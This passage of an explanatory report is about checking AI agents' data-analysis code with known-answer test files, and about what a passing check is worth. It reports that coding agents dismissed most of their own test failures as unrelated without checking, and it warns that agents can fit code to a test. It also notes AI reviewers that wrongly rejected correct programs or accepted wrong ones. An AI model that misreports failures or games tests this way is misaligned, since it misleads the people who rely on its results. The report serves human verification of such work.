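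It also matters that a person, not the agent, judges the result. In *FeatureArc* (2026), ten coding agents extended software in stages. In 367 stages, the agent's last test failed. In 321 of these (87%), the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated or already present, but it had run the same test on the starting code to check in only 23 of those 321.

### What the check exposes and what it misses

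The test file gives a different result for each of these common faults:

| Fault in the code | Drug average | Placebo average | Difference | Exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 6 | +24 | |
| Group labels swapped | 6 | 30 | −24 | Yes |
| First patient read as a heading | 30 | 8 | +22 | Yes |
| Last row left out | 30 | 3.5 | +26.5 | Yes |
| Blank counted as zero | 30 | 4.5 | +25.5 | Yes |
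| Labels shifted down one row | 17 | 24 | −7 | Yes |
| Median used instead of the mean | 23 | 5 | +18 | Yes |
| Every row duplicated | 30 | 6 | +24 | Only by the patient counts |

Writing down the counts is meant to catch the last fault. Duplicating every row leaves both averages correct, but the analysis will treat the sample as twice its real size and understate the uncertainty.

The check can't expose errors in the real data, such as outcomes a laboratory recorded incorrectly or a faulty series like Uzbekistan's economic figures.

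It also misses faults that depend on something the test file lacks. The real file might have "DRUG" in some rows and "Drug" in others, or use −99 for a missing result. In the COPD trial, the second error affected only patients who had died after the study period, so only a test file with such a patient could have exposed it. One remedy is to copy the real file and replace only the outcomes, which preserves its labels and formatting. Checks that run on the real tables during the analysis, like those in RADAR, can catch some of the remaining faults.

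As in the debt study, the check can't settle a dispute over which sample to use either, such as whether to include patients who dropped out early. It also can't catch a mistake in a codebook that both the person and the agent rely on.

The agent's own tests are worth keeping as a supplement. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared tests in more than 200,000 files and found that agents cover common boundary cases, such as zeros and missing inputs, more often than people do. But a test in which every outcome is zero can't detect swapped groups, because the difference is zero either way.

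If the code fails the check, the person has to decide how much to tell the agent. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the work before it. Telling the agents only that verification had failed, and allowing one repair per failed request, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. For the two models they tested further, one round of feedback that named the failing tests worked about as well as three rounds that reported only the failure.

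More detail about a failure helps the agent repair the code, but it also helps the agent fit the test. The person can avoid this problem by explaining the failure in full and then preparing a new test file with different numbers. Rerunning the earlier tests is also important, because the repairs in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment broke parts of the software that had worked.

### What a pass is worth

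The value of a pass depends on how many analyses contain errors and how many of those errors the check catches. If *e* is the share of analyses with an error, *d* is the share of errors the check catches, and *f* is the share of sound analyses that it wrongly fails, then

chance of an error after a pass = *e*(1 − *d*) / [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

As an illustration, take 2,000 analyses, of which 25% (500) contain an error. The check wrongly fails 5% of the 1,500 sound ones, so 1,425 of them pass:

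| Errors the check catches | Faulty analyses that pass | All analyses that pass | Chance of an error after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 475 | 1,900 | 25% |
| 60% | 200 | 1,625 | 12% |
| 95% | 25 | 1,450 | 1.7% |

In the first row, the check fails faulty and sound analyses equally often, so a pass provides no information. At 60% detection, a pass halves the risk of error, but about one in eight analyses that pass is still wrong. At 95% detection, the risk falls below 2%.

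The agents' own tests in *FeatureArc* were close to the first row. Hidden tests found errors in 49.6% of all stages, and in 47.3% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing. The agent's tests were passing at the end of about 70% of the faulty stages and 77% of the sound ones.

False alarms have little effect on the value of a pass, but they make a failure less informative, as they did for the AI reader in Dong's test. If a check detects 60% of errors, 80% of its failures indicate real errors, but that share would drop to 29% if the check failed half of the sound analyses. The strict AI reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment came close to that false-alarm rate, rejecting 41% to 58% of correct programs, while the lenient ones accepted 77% to 95% of wrong programs.

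A second check adds most when it catches different errors from the first. If two checks each catch 60% of errors independently, the chance of an error after two passes falls to about 6%, but it stays at about 12% if the second check misses exactly the same errors as the first. Two test files for the average by group would probably miss the same bad input data, so comparing the data with an outside record would be more useful than a second test file.

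In practice nobody knows a check's detection rate, but a team can estimate it by planting faults in a correct version of the code. If the check catches all of 20 planted faults, the team can be 95% confident only that it catches more than 86% of faults of that kind. To be equally confident that it catches more than 95%, the team would need it to catch all of 59 planted faults. Real errors may also be harder to catch, because people plant the faults they have thought of.

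### Cost, and who supplies the answer

The computing cost of a check is usually small. Hamdi and colleagues' most successful pair of agents cost $65.72 for 85 programs, or about 77 cents each, including programming and testing. The larger burden is the time an expert spends working out the correct answers.

Suppose a check takes two hours, and a false alarm takes four hours to investigate. If 25% of analyses are wrong, and the check flags 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones, it has a 15% chance of catching a real error and a 3.75% chance of raising a false alarm. The expected time per check is 2 + 0.0375 × 4 = 2.15 hours. Dividing this by 0.15 gives about 14 hours per error caught, so the check saves time on average if an uncaught error would take more than about 14 hours to deal with later. Correcting a published paper would almost certainly take longer than that.

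The same test file can check any program that does the same job. This is especially useful with agents, which often write new code for each run, as long as none of them has seen the answers. Running the check early also helps. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, agents were about twice as likely to fail a request when the work it built on contained an undetected mistake.

Known-answer checks are possible even in a new field, where nobody may know the answer to the research question. An analyst can calculate that the seven invented patients give +24 without knowing whether the drug works.

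For more complicated analyses, a basic principle can sometimes supply the answer. One of the finite-element programs had reproduced an exact solution for a uniform deformation almost perfectly. The testing agent then moved the object's whole boundary by the same distance in the same direction. It knew without solving the equations that every point inside should move the same way, but the program gave the wrong movement for an interior point. This failure led the other agent to find an incorrect derivative.

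Simulated data with a planted effect are another option. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) point out in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* that researchers know the truth in a simulation by construction, but that simulations often don't represent real data adequately. Physicists also use *control regions*, parts of the real data where they assume the effect they are looking for is absent, but that assumption can be wrong. No test can fully validate a method for a situation nobody has observed, which is where a new discovery would lie.

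This is a serious limit on claims that a method suits a new kind of data. It matters much less for the mistakes in this report, since a swapped label or a missing row would also spoil the analysis of simulated data. But a person should at least specify the simulation, because if the same agent designs the simulation and writes the analysis, one misunderstanding can affect both.

### Whether passing checks breeds false confidence

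Critics of routine checks can argue that people stop looking for errors once a check passes. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) offers some evidence of this danger. In the study, agents wrote new versions of standard software tools, including make, which builds programs from their source code. Their version of make passed all the tests they had written for it, but at first it could build little beyond a simple program. Attempts to build real software exposed many missing features, which took about another week to fix.

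The harm from false confidence depends on what the check replaces. Suppose a careful reader of the code finds half of the 500 faulty analyses in the earlier example, leaving 250. If the team stops reading the code and relies on a check that catches 60%, 200 remain, which is slightly better. If the check catches only 30%, 350 remain, and the team would have been better off without it. Using both the reader and the 60% check leaves 100, provided they miss errors independently.

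The objection is therefore a good reason not to let a weak check replace a better one. It doesn't justify doing without checks, because people can be just as confident without them, as Chang was in the program that swapped his columns. A team can also reduce the danger by reporting exactly what passed. Readers may take "verified" to mean that everything is correct. It is more accurate to say that, on seven invented patients, the code assigned the groups correctly, counted each patient once and ignored the missing result, and that nobody has yet compared the real outcomes with the hospital's records.
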